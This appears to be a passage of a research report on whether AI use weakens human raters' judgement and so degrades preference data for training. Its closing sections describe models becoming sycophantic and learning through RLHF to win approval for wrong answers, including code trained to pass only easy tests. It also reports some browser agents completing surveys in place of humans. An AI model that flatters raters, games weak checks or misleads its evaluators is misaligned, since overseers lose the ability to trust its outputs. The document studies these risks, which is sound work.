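*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites only one study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres before and after the centres introduced software that detects possible growths during a colonoscopy. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those examinations.

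The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the examinations were not assigned at random, so the patients may have differed. If the centres tended to use the software on people who were likely to have growths, for example, there would have been fewer to find in everyone else. If the drop is real, it happened surprisingly fast. These doctors had worked with the software for at most three months, whereas Bainbridge worried about operators who had spent a long time watching a machine.

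Beginners may respond differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy using detection software with doctors who had trained conventionally. Those trained with the software later did better on quality measures when they worked independently. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. Still, software that points out growths might teach beginners what growths look like, whereas experts already know this and risk losing the habit of searching.

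Spotting an adenoma is a bit like spotting a fault in an answer, since both require noticing something nobody has pointed out. But the Polish doctors weren't judging an AI's work, and they didn't face the added difficulty that a faulty answer can include a fluent explanation that makes it seem right.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment that is closer to Hanna's work. They recruited 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, code reading and debugging, all of which people need when they supervise AI-written code.

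The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale than those without it, and they weren't significantly faster. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the average scores as 50% with the assistant and 67% without. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so the result can't have been convenient for the company.

The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation. If scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore one from the group with AI about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of this estimate to nearly twice it. A pilot with 20 people found an even bigger gap, although the assistant did save time in that study.

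The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them to recognise errors. Missing that practice could make people worse at rating code, because a rater who compares two programs has to notice which one is broken.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the assisted programmers by what they did. The twelve who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other twelve asked about concepts, requested explanations along with the code, or questioned the assistant about code it had written. They averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no assistant. But people chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations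 might have learned more anyway.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause larger losses than chat assistants, because people using agents don't even have to work out what to ask, but they didn't test this. They gave the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment shows that people learned less in an hour, but it doesn't show that experienced programmers lost anything they already knew. A company could hire raters who learned their trade before they had AI, though it would find fewer of them each year.

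Other evidence on lasting skill is weaker. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which frequent AI users showed worse critical thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. They also cite an experiment in which AI improved people's work on tasks such as drafting a welcome email. The improvement disappeared when people went back to working alone, but that doesn't mean they ended up worse than they started.

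Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) showed reduced connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They describe this as initial evidence of a cognitive cost. The study is poor support for premise 1, because someone who writes less of an essay would probably do less mental work on it anyway, and brain connectivity during writing doesn't show whether that person could still tell a good essay from a bad one.

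### Accepting a wrong answer

Overreliance, which psychologists also study as automation bias, can make people judge badly even if their skills are intact. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

Researchers studied this in three experiments, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, the tempting answer is that the pen costs $1. The correct answer is 50 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others, each with a short explanation.

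In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

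A chatbot doesn't have to be very good to help overall in this setting. If it is right on a share p of the puzzles and people keep using it in the same way, their expected accuracy is

$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1-p)$$

This exceeds 45.8 once p is above about 36%. A chatbot that is nearly always right would therefore raise people's scores a lot. But people would rarely correct its few mistakes, and developers need raters to do that.

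In the second experiment, with 485 participants, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it made people worse at telling good advice from bad. This is weak evidence against the idea that rushed raters become easier to mislead, since the limit may have been too mild or the study too small to show an effect.

The third experiment tested whether people try harder when they have a reason to. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants.

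This is encouraging, but the money and feedback also raised people's accuracy without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Compared with having no chatbot, a misleading one therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without the incentives and about 19 with them. Each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot in this experiment, so the difference between 12 and 19 may not mean much. Still, there is no sign that trying harder made bad advice less harmful.

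There is also no sign that the chatbot left people worse at reasoning once they couldn't use it. In the second experiment, everyone had one randomly placed puzzle on which the chatbot was unavailable. Participants without the time limit solved 46.9% of those puzzles, about the same as people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. However, the two groups came from different samples, and using a chatbot for a few minutes is very different from using one for a few months.

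Accepting a wrong answer because it comes with a convincing explanation is much the same mistake as giving such an answer a thumbs-up. Comparing two answers is less like what Shaw and Nave's participants did. If one answer puts the pen at $1 and the other at 50 cents, the rater can tell that one of them is wrong, a clue those participants didn't have.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its bad advice. If months of good results raise people's trust, AI use could make them worse raters in this way. Shaw and Nave measured how much people trusted AI but not how they came to trust it, so they can't say whether heavy use was the cause.

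### Approvals over a session

The evidence on fatigue comes mostly from Claude Code. Most of the requests behind its 97% approval rate were probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

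Tiredness or habit could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but fatigue from the session can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work. Others may have cared less because a bad command in a test environment couldn't damage anything of theirs. The fall is also hard to interpret if Anthropic didn't randomize when the command appeared, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check.

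Users are much more demanding when Claude Code shows them plans, and they reject 39%. In the invented example of Hanna and her peers, programmers rejected only 25% of plans even in January, when they were reading carefully. Real users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% isn't the rate at which they catch faults. But reading two answers and picking one, as a rater does, is more like reviewing a plan than allowing a single command, so the permission figures probably overstate how careless people would be as raters. It would be more useful to know whether users reject fewer plans as a session goes on, but Anthropic doesn't report this.

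Many users no longer review every command. Anthropic reports that 62% have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to let it run without approving its steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures from February 2026, in which new users did this in about 20% of sessions and users with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users.

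Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That could be a better use of their attention. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps in a day and ten of them are dangerous. A programmer who glances at every request and catches 14% of the dangerous ones, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, would stop one or two of the ten.

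Now suppose she lets the agent run and reads only 30 steps closely, catching 70% of the dangers among them. This new habit is an improvement only if she can tell which steps are likely to be dangerous. If she knows the agent well enough to choose 30 steps that include six of the ten dangerous ones, she stops about four. If she chooses at random, the 30 steps include only one or two, and she stops about one.

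The figures don't show whether experienced users interrupt to fix a real problem or because they have thought of a different feature. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) describes a "steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some people may just be changing default settings they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more skilled or more trusting from the start.

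Even if the programmer directs her attention well, her feedback could make poor training data. If a developer treated every uninterrupted step as an approval, the 170 steps she never read would all count in the agent's favour. Using only her interruptions would give the developer fewer data points, but each would reflect an actual decision.

None of these studies measured how the quality of preference ratings changes over a session or with a rater's workload. A company that already uses planted questions could find out by placing one at a random point in each rater's day.

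### Whether people will adapt

Some object that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and that the effects found so far are modest. On this view, oversight designed around today's findings would address a temporary problem.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are harder to check than search results and are changing too fast. They also point to a growing number of people who describe losing their ability to concentrate on an agent's work. Improving agents can make some failures worse, they argue, citing research in which better reasoning made agents more prone to tool hallucination, which includes inventing a tool that doesn't exist and misreporting what a real one returned.

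The personal accounts add little evidence, since people who feel fine have less reason to write one. The speed at which AI systems change is a better argument, because a programmer who has spent months learning what mistakes one version of an agent makes may find that the next version makes different ones.

There is some evidence that people can adapt. Half of the assisted programmers whom Shen and Tamkin sorted were using the assistant in ways associated with good quiz scores. The assisted group also rated their own learning lower than the other group did, so they seem to have noticed that they were learning less. Better design might help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to reflect on their own thinking, reduced how much thinking they handed over to a language model.

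But people can adapt only to mistakes they find out about. Someone who relied on a search engine's wrong opening hours soon found the shop closed. Shaw and Nave's participants learned within seconds whether they had been right, yet they still followed wrong advice more than half the time. Hanna might not discover the missing refund records for months, and a contractor who picks the worse of two answers may never find out. So the comparison with search engines is most convincing for tasks where people soon notice errors, such as when code crashes, and least convincing for advice that only sounds good.

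Adaptation also serves the user's purposes, which may differ from the developer's. A programmer who has learned that she can safely approve most commands without reading them is using her time sensibly, but those approvals are nearly worthless as training data because she hasn't judged the commands. People could therefore adapt very well to agents while the feedback they provide gets worse.

It isn't yet known whether people in general are losing skills. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing measurements can't settle the question. Companies' records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it. Controlled studies measure unaided ability, but only in small groups, and their results depend heavily on how the AI helps. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to their results on tests taken without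 AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or evaluations.

### Performance, skill and judgement of AI output

"AI makes people worse" can mean that they perform worse while using it, that they perform worse later without it, or that they become worse at judging AI output. People can suffer one of these effects without the others. In colonoscopy, for example, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect adenomas better with AI, although they also removed 39% more growths of a type that usually doesn't need removing. The Polish doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas without the software, but patients whose doctors always use it could still be better off.

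| Task | Performance while using AI | Performance later without AI | Judgement of AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Better detection in randomised trials | Possibly worse for experienced doctors | No data |
| Learning a Python library | Not significantly faster | Lower quiz scores | No direct data, but weaker debugging |
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Better when the AI is right, worse when it is wrong | No sign of a decline after a few minutes | People usually accept wrong answers |
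| Approving an agent's commands | No data | No data | Poor early in a session, apparently worse later |

Ratings depend directly only on how well people judge AI output, so the loss of a skill matters if the rater needs that skill to tell the answers apart. People can tell which of two soups is burnt without knowing how to cook, but they may need to know how to debug to tell which of two programs will fail. Shen and Tamkin's result is therefore a good reason to worry about ratings of code, but a much weaker one to worry about ratings of poems.

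The two studies that measured judgement of AI output don't show that long use makes it worse. Shaw and Nave found that people often accept wrong answers, which would bias ratings whether or not AI use had changed the raters' judgement. Anthropic found an apparent decline over a session, which a night's sleep might reverse. Heavy users might even become better judges, because they have seen more of an AI's mistakes and know what to look for.

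## Do the people who supply ratings lean on AI themselves?

People's weakened judgement can damage a model only if the developer uses their ratings. This is premise 2, and it is hard to check because companies disclose little about their raters. Ratings come mainly from contractors whom developers hire through other firms, crowdworkers who do small tasks on open platforms, and ordinary users.

Raters might ask a chatbot which answer is better and submit its verdict. They might also judge the answers themselves, but badly, for example because a coding agent has done all their debugging for a year. Nearly all the evidence is about raters who let a chatbot judge for them, while Mitchell and colleagues' argument is mostly about people whose own judgement has declined.

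### Contractors who rate answers for a living

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI to do their work. Some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document Cox obtained. Two of the three people Cox spoke to on OpenAI projects said that people had lost their jobs over AI use, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

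Some contractors review other contractors' work for signs of AI use. Their instructions forbid them to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. The instructions also forbid AI detectors, describing them as unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and they mustn't tell a suspect which signs they noticed. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

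New Scientist heard similar stories from AI trainers in June 2026, according to HuffPost Greece. A worker using the pseudonym Alice said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI, but she doubted that they could stop it. She said only careless people get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual giveaways. Another worker, Bob, used AI despite the ban and was then promoted to a job catching others who did the same. His employer's software took screenshots at random, and in them he would find ChatGPT open in another tab or folders with incriminating names.

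A third worker, Carol, began by asking AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through a chatbot. She now uses one model to help write a scenario and another to help make the files that go with it. Of these accounts, hers comes closest to describing growing dependence on AI, but she describes creating test material, not choosing between answers.

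All these accounts are anonymous, and none gives a rate. "Tons" in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 20%. Even a full count of dismissals wouldn't tell us how many people used AI, because it would leave out those who hid it well and might include some who just write like a chatbot. The accounts do show that the problem is common enough for companies to write detailed rules about it and dismiss people for breaking them.

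Rating is often dull work. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They judge whether the replies answer the question and whether they are patronising, flattering or full of emojis. They flag obvious errors but don't otherwise check facts. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

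A fourth contractor told Cox that they choose answers at random or deliberately pick the worst one. Always picking the worse answer amounts to flipping the labels, so a few such raters would do little harm. The contractor also doubted that it made much difference, because so many other people were rating.

### Time limits and pay

Tight deadlines can make raters careless whether or not they use AI. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report on raters who work on Google's AI through outside firms. According to the report, they handle dozens of tasks a day and have ten minutes for each. Forty such tasks would take nearly seven hours, long enough for fatigue to set in. The contractors who tested OpenAI's CriticGPT spent about five times as long on each piece of code as these raters have for each task.

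Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria, who worked on a contract for a leading AI lab. The client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. The workforce also tripled. She went from 20 paid hours a week to three in her final two weeks, and spent unpaid hours refreshing the page, hoping for a new task. Under these rules, a rater who needs an extra ten minutes to find a subtle fault may not be paid for the task.

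Pay varies widely. The Project Lily reviewer reported earning over $50 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports a rate of $7 for a worker in Germany, which is below the minimum wage. It also reports that Outlier, a platform for AI training work, advertised jobs in Britain at less than the legal minimum of £12.21. Outlier belongs to Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, according to Nieman Lab. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over complaints that included unpaid waiting time.

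A developer can't be sure who is supplying the ratings. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. A company might test a physicist's knowledge and then receive ratings from whoever bought the physicist's account.

Deadlines and low pay would harm ratings even if nobody used AI, so none of this supports premise 1. But these pressures may help explain why raters turn to chatbots. Carol blamed her fear of losing work, and Alice said that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. None of these reports compares AI use among well-paid and badly paid raters, though, so it isn't clear how much raising pay would help.

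### Crowdworkers and written answers

Contractors' accounts don't give rates of AI use, but researchers have estimated them for crowdworkers, at least for tasks that involve writing. Veselovsky and colleagues made the first estimate in 2023, when they asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise text. They used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

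In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) report a newer measurement from July and August 2025. They paid people $1.25 to complete a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on a web page that recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once for every written question or who admitted to using AI.

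They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. With so few people, the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. A flag doesn't prove that someone used AI, since a person might write an answer in another program and paste it in. The method would also miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer.

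Other figures for Prolific are higher. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted to using them, even those whose pasting looked suspicious. Rates seem to depend heavily on the platform, the task and how researchers ask.

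Xu and Malkin also tested countermeasures. When they asked a new group on Prolific to agree to work without AI, they flagged nobody, but they had flagged only four people without the request, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. On Mechanical Turk they made AI harder to use by disabling copying and pasting, but this didn't get people to do the work properly. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

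Catching people by their speed may not work well either. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. A hundred of them had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those had noticed AI use. Unusually fast work was a sign for 28 of the 44. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects also look for it, among other signs. In Xu and Malkin's study, though, flagged participants took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes instead of six. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people who use AI finish early.

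Style is a better clue, but still imperfect. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers read the answers and judged whether AI had written them. They did not suspect 11 participants who had been flagged on other evidence, and they suspected six who had not. Contractors who tell a chatbot to avoid its usual phrases, as Alice recommends, would presumably be harder to spot.

The 44 in 100 figure is the share of researchers who noticed AI use at least once, not the share of crowdworkers who used it. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to have noticed it (60%), perhaps because they had run more studies. Six of the 44 said they had kept suspect answers in their data without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

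### From writing to choosing

Of the 100 surveyed researchers who had experience using crowdworkers, 58 had used them to evaluate models' outputs and 38 to gather training data, both of which are close to rating. But the survey asked only about written answers, and people may behave differently when they just have to choose between two responses.

Pasting from a chatbot saves effort for someone who has to write 50 words, but a bored rater who only has to click A or B would probably guess. Guessing takes a second, whereas consulting a chatbot means copying both answers, waiting and reading the verdict. Raters are more tempted to use a chatbot when they are conscientious and the comparison is hard, such as one between two long proofs. They are also more tempted when they have to explain their choice, and Project Lily's contractors have to write critiques as well as give ratings.

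One result from Xu and Malkin suggests that people who use AI to write survey answers may also be careless with multiple-choice questions. Their survey included a multiple-choice question that tested whether people had understood a paragraph. All three chatbots they tested answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the flagged participants did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest without reading. If raters do the same, many of those who paste in written answers will supply preference data made up mostly of their own guesses, with few choices made by a chatbot. But Xu and Malkin don't know how participants answered the multiple-choice questions.

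AI use is harder to detect when raters choose between answers than when they write text. A choice contains no suspicious phrases, and a rater can photograph the screen and ask a chatbot on a phone. The best remaining evidence may be that many raters make the same unusual mistakes as a particular model.

AI agents that control a web browser could make it easier for raters to let AI choose for them, because the agents can click as well as write. Xu and Malkin tested three of these agents on a survey in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused to complete it in all 90 attempts. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts but refused every time when the survey included a request not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed the version with that request in 7 of 30 attempts. A plain request may therefore stop some agents, at least until people find better ways to instruct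 them.

### Ordinary users

Ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers already use AI. If premise 1 is true, the heaviest users would be the most affected, so it matters whether they also supply most of the ratings.

They have more chances to react. Let h be the share of heavy users, m the number of answers a typical user sees each day, and c the chance that the user reacts to an answer. The share of reactions that comes from heavy users is

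$$\frac{h\,m_{\text{heavy}}\,c_{\text{heavy}}}{h\,m_{\text{heavy}}\,c_{\text{heavy}} + (1-h)\,m_{\text{light}}\,c_{\text{light}}}$$

Suppose 10% of users see 50 answers a day and the rest see three. If everyone reacts to one answer in a thousand, about the rate at which Meta's users left hearts, the heavy users supply 65% of the reactions. If heavy users react half as often as light ones, perhaps because they have lost interest in the buttons, they still supply 48%. Their share falls below 25% only if they react less than a fifth as often.

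These numbers are invented. The real split depends on how often each group clicks and which clicks the developer uses. If the developer accepted the same small number of reactions from each person, the heavy users' share would be much closer to 10%.

Some of the heaviest users may not be in the data. ChatGPT's default settings allow OpenAI to improve its models with consumers' chats but not with chats from Enterprise, Business or Educational customers, according to Tom's Hardware. The data may therefore include a student who asks ChatGPT three questions a week at home but not a lawyer who drafts contracts with it all day on her firm's account. Experienced users of Claude Code are also more likely to let it run without approving its steps, so they may supply fewer approvals per session than beginners.

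Ordinary users aren't paid to rate responses, so they have little reason to ask another chatbot whether to click thumbs up, and their reactions are probably their own. If long use of AI has made them easier to please, that will show up in their feedback, including the thumbs-up data OpenAI has used in training.

### Borrowed verdicts and weakened judgement

When a rater submits a chatbot's verdict, the feedback is labelled as human but comes from an AI. This is a different problem from AI use weakening a rater's own judgement, which lowers the quality of real human feedback. The two problems can have opposite effects on the figures that a company is likely to monitor.

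Suppose a company collects ratings on 1,000 pairs of answers about tenancy law, each with one correct answer. On 900 of the pairs, a popular chatbot picks the correct answer 95% of the time. The other 100 depend on a recent change in the law, and the chatbot always picks the outdated answer. Careful raters look up the law and are right 80% of the time on all the pairs. Degraded raters no longer look it up and are right 70% of the time. The table assumes that people make their mistakes independently and that the chatbot picks the same answer for every rater.

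| Source of the label | Correct on the 900 pairs | Correct on the 100 pairs | Correct overall | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Rater who submits the chatbot's verdict | 95% | 0% | 85.5% | 100% |
| Degraded rater | 70% | 70% | 70% | 58% |

Verdicts copied from a chatbot raise both overall accuracy and agreement between raters, so a company might give these raters a bonus. But the copied verdicts are wrong on every pair where the company most needs a human to correct the chatbot. The company is also paying a person for labels that a model could supply far more cheaply. Raters whose own judgment has weakened score lower on both measures here, although their agreement could rise if they all came to favour the same kind of wrong answer.

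Raters who copy their verdicts from AI can also undermine a method that uses human labels to correct an AI judge, such as the one Xia and colleagues propose. In the earlier example, the method used labels from careful people and subtracted 25 percentage points from an AI judge's preference for smooth plans. If 40% of those labels had come from the judge itself, the method would have subtracted only 15 points.

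We can't rely on a small amount of human data to fix this. In New Scientist's report, as recounted by HuffPost Greece, Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham said that models can "collapse", losing much of their ability, if developers train them on AI-generated content. He thought this probably wasn't happening, because even 10% human data prevents it. He may be right about collapse, but a reward model learns to prefer the answer that most labels favour. If careful people supplied 10% of the labels in the tenancy example and the chatbot supplied the rest, only 8% of the labels on the 100 pairs would favour the correct answer. The reward model would learn to strongly prefer the answer based on outdated law.

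Banning AI is a sensible way to stop raters from submitting a chatbot's verdicts as their own, as long as the company can enforce the ban and the raters can do the work alone. Raters who can't work alone may guess instead, as some participants on Mechanical Turk may have done. A strict ban also rules out help that can improve ratings, such as the search results and quotations that Jain and colleagues gave their raters.

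A rater whose skills have been weakened by AI use hasn't broken any rule. Bianet reports that raters include programmers, lawyers and journalists, and that some do the work on top of a full-time job. Hanna could spend the day approving a coding agent's plans, then rate code for an AI developer in the evening without opening a chatbot. Her employer's screenshots of the rating work would show her reading both answers and choosing one. If her day job had left her unable to spot a missing refund record, the company would still store her choice as an expert's judgement.

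Mercor can forbid its experts to use AI on its projects, but not easily in the jobs that made them experts. It could ask how much they use AI in those jobs, then compare how well heavy and light users answer planted questions without help. The accounts from 404 Media and New Scientist don't show how well raters can judge without AI, because they only describe what raters did during a task.

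## Does training exploit raters' weaknesses?

If Hanna and many raters like her miss the same kind of fault, premise 4 implies that training will make that fault more common. Researchers have tested this on people with little time and on simulated users who were easy to please. OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to a test on ChatGPT's users. The main experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models far less capable than today's, so later attempts to check the results matter as much as the results themselves.

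### A pull towards agreement

Raters were inclined to favour agreement before AI use could have changed them much. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then worked out which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also tended to prefer the more truthful answer.

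No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning a comparison by more than about six percentage points. But a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24. Under the reweighting formula at β = 4, that lead would raise the share of agreeing answers from 20% to about 40%, if the answers didn't differ in any other way that affected the reward.

Sharma and colleagues also gave crowdworkers a harder choice. In each of 266 cases, a user stated a misconception. One answer explained why it was wrong, and the other agreed with it. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, the team generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception sounded more plausible. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude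 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

These crowdworkers seem to have found well-written falsehoods convincing. They weren't just enjoying being told they were right, because they weren't the users who held the misconceptions. This supports premise 3, that raters' mistakes favour particular kinds of output, but it doesn't show whether AI use makes the bias worse.

Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they checked whether training exploits the bias. They showed models famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. Answers repeated the mistake less often when Claude 2's reward model picked the best of up to 32, but more often as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before that training, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

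Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined the Anthropic dataset along with data from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Raters for the Anthropic data chose as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote on two models' answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The researchers separated agreement that the user's claim deserved from agreement that it didn't, since confirming a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, isn't flattery. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

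| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

These results confirm the pull toward agreement but make it look weaker and less general. In the Anthropic data, it was much stronger when the user was factually right than when the user was wrong about a moral question. Training could still cause a problem, because a reward model trained mostly on examples where raters rightly preferred agreement may learn to reward agreement in general.

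Chatbot Arena is the worrying case, because its users clearly preferred answers that supported them when they were wrong about morals or relationships. They were judging replies to their own messages, so this fits Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture that people in that position give more sycophantic ratings. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and raters, which could explain the result instead. The most recent dataset has the smallest pull towards sycophancy, whereas a general decline in raters' judgement might have produced the opposite. Because of the same differences between datasets, this is only weak evidence against such a decline.

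Training with AI judges can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using AI judges whose marking instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The team had looked for values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

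### Wrong answers that win approval

Models may also win undeserved approval without agreeing with the user. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for other ways by testing whether people made more mistakes when judging a model after RLHF than before it.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, which was typically several thousand words long. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which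 version of the model they were judging.

The team could check these judgements because both tasks have known answers. People without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each reading question, and the programming puzzles had an average of 34 unit tests each.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests.

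| Source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, approval rose while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty doesn't distort it. Evaluators accepted about 30 of every 100 wrong programs in that column before training and 48 after.

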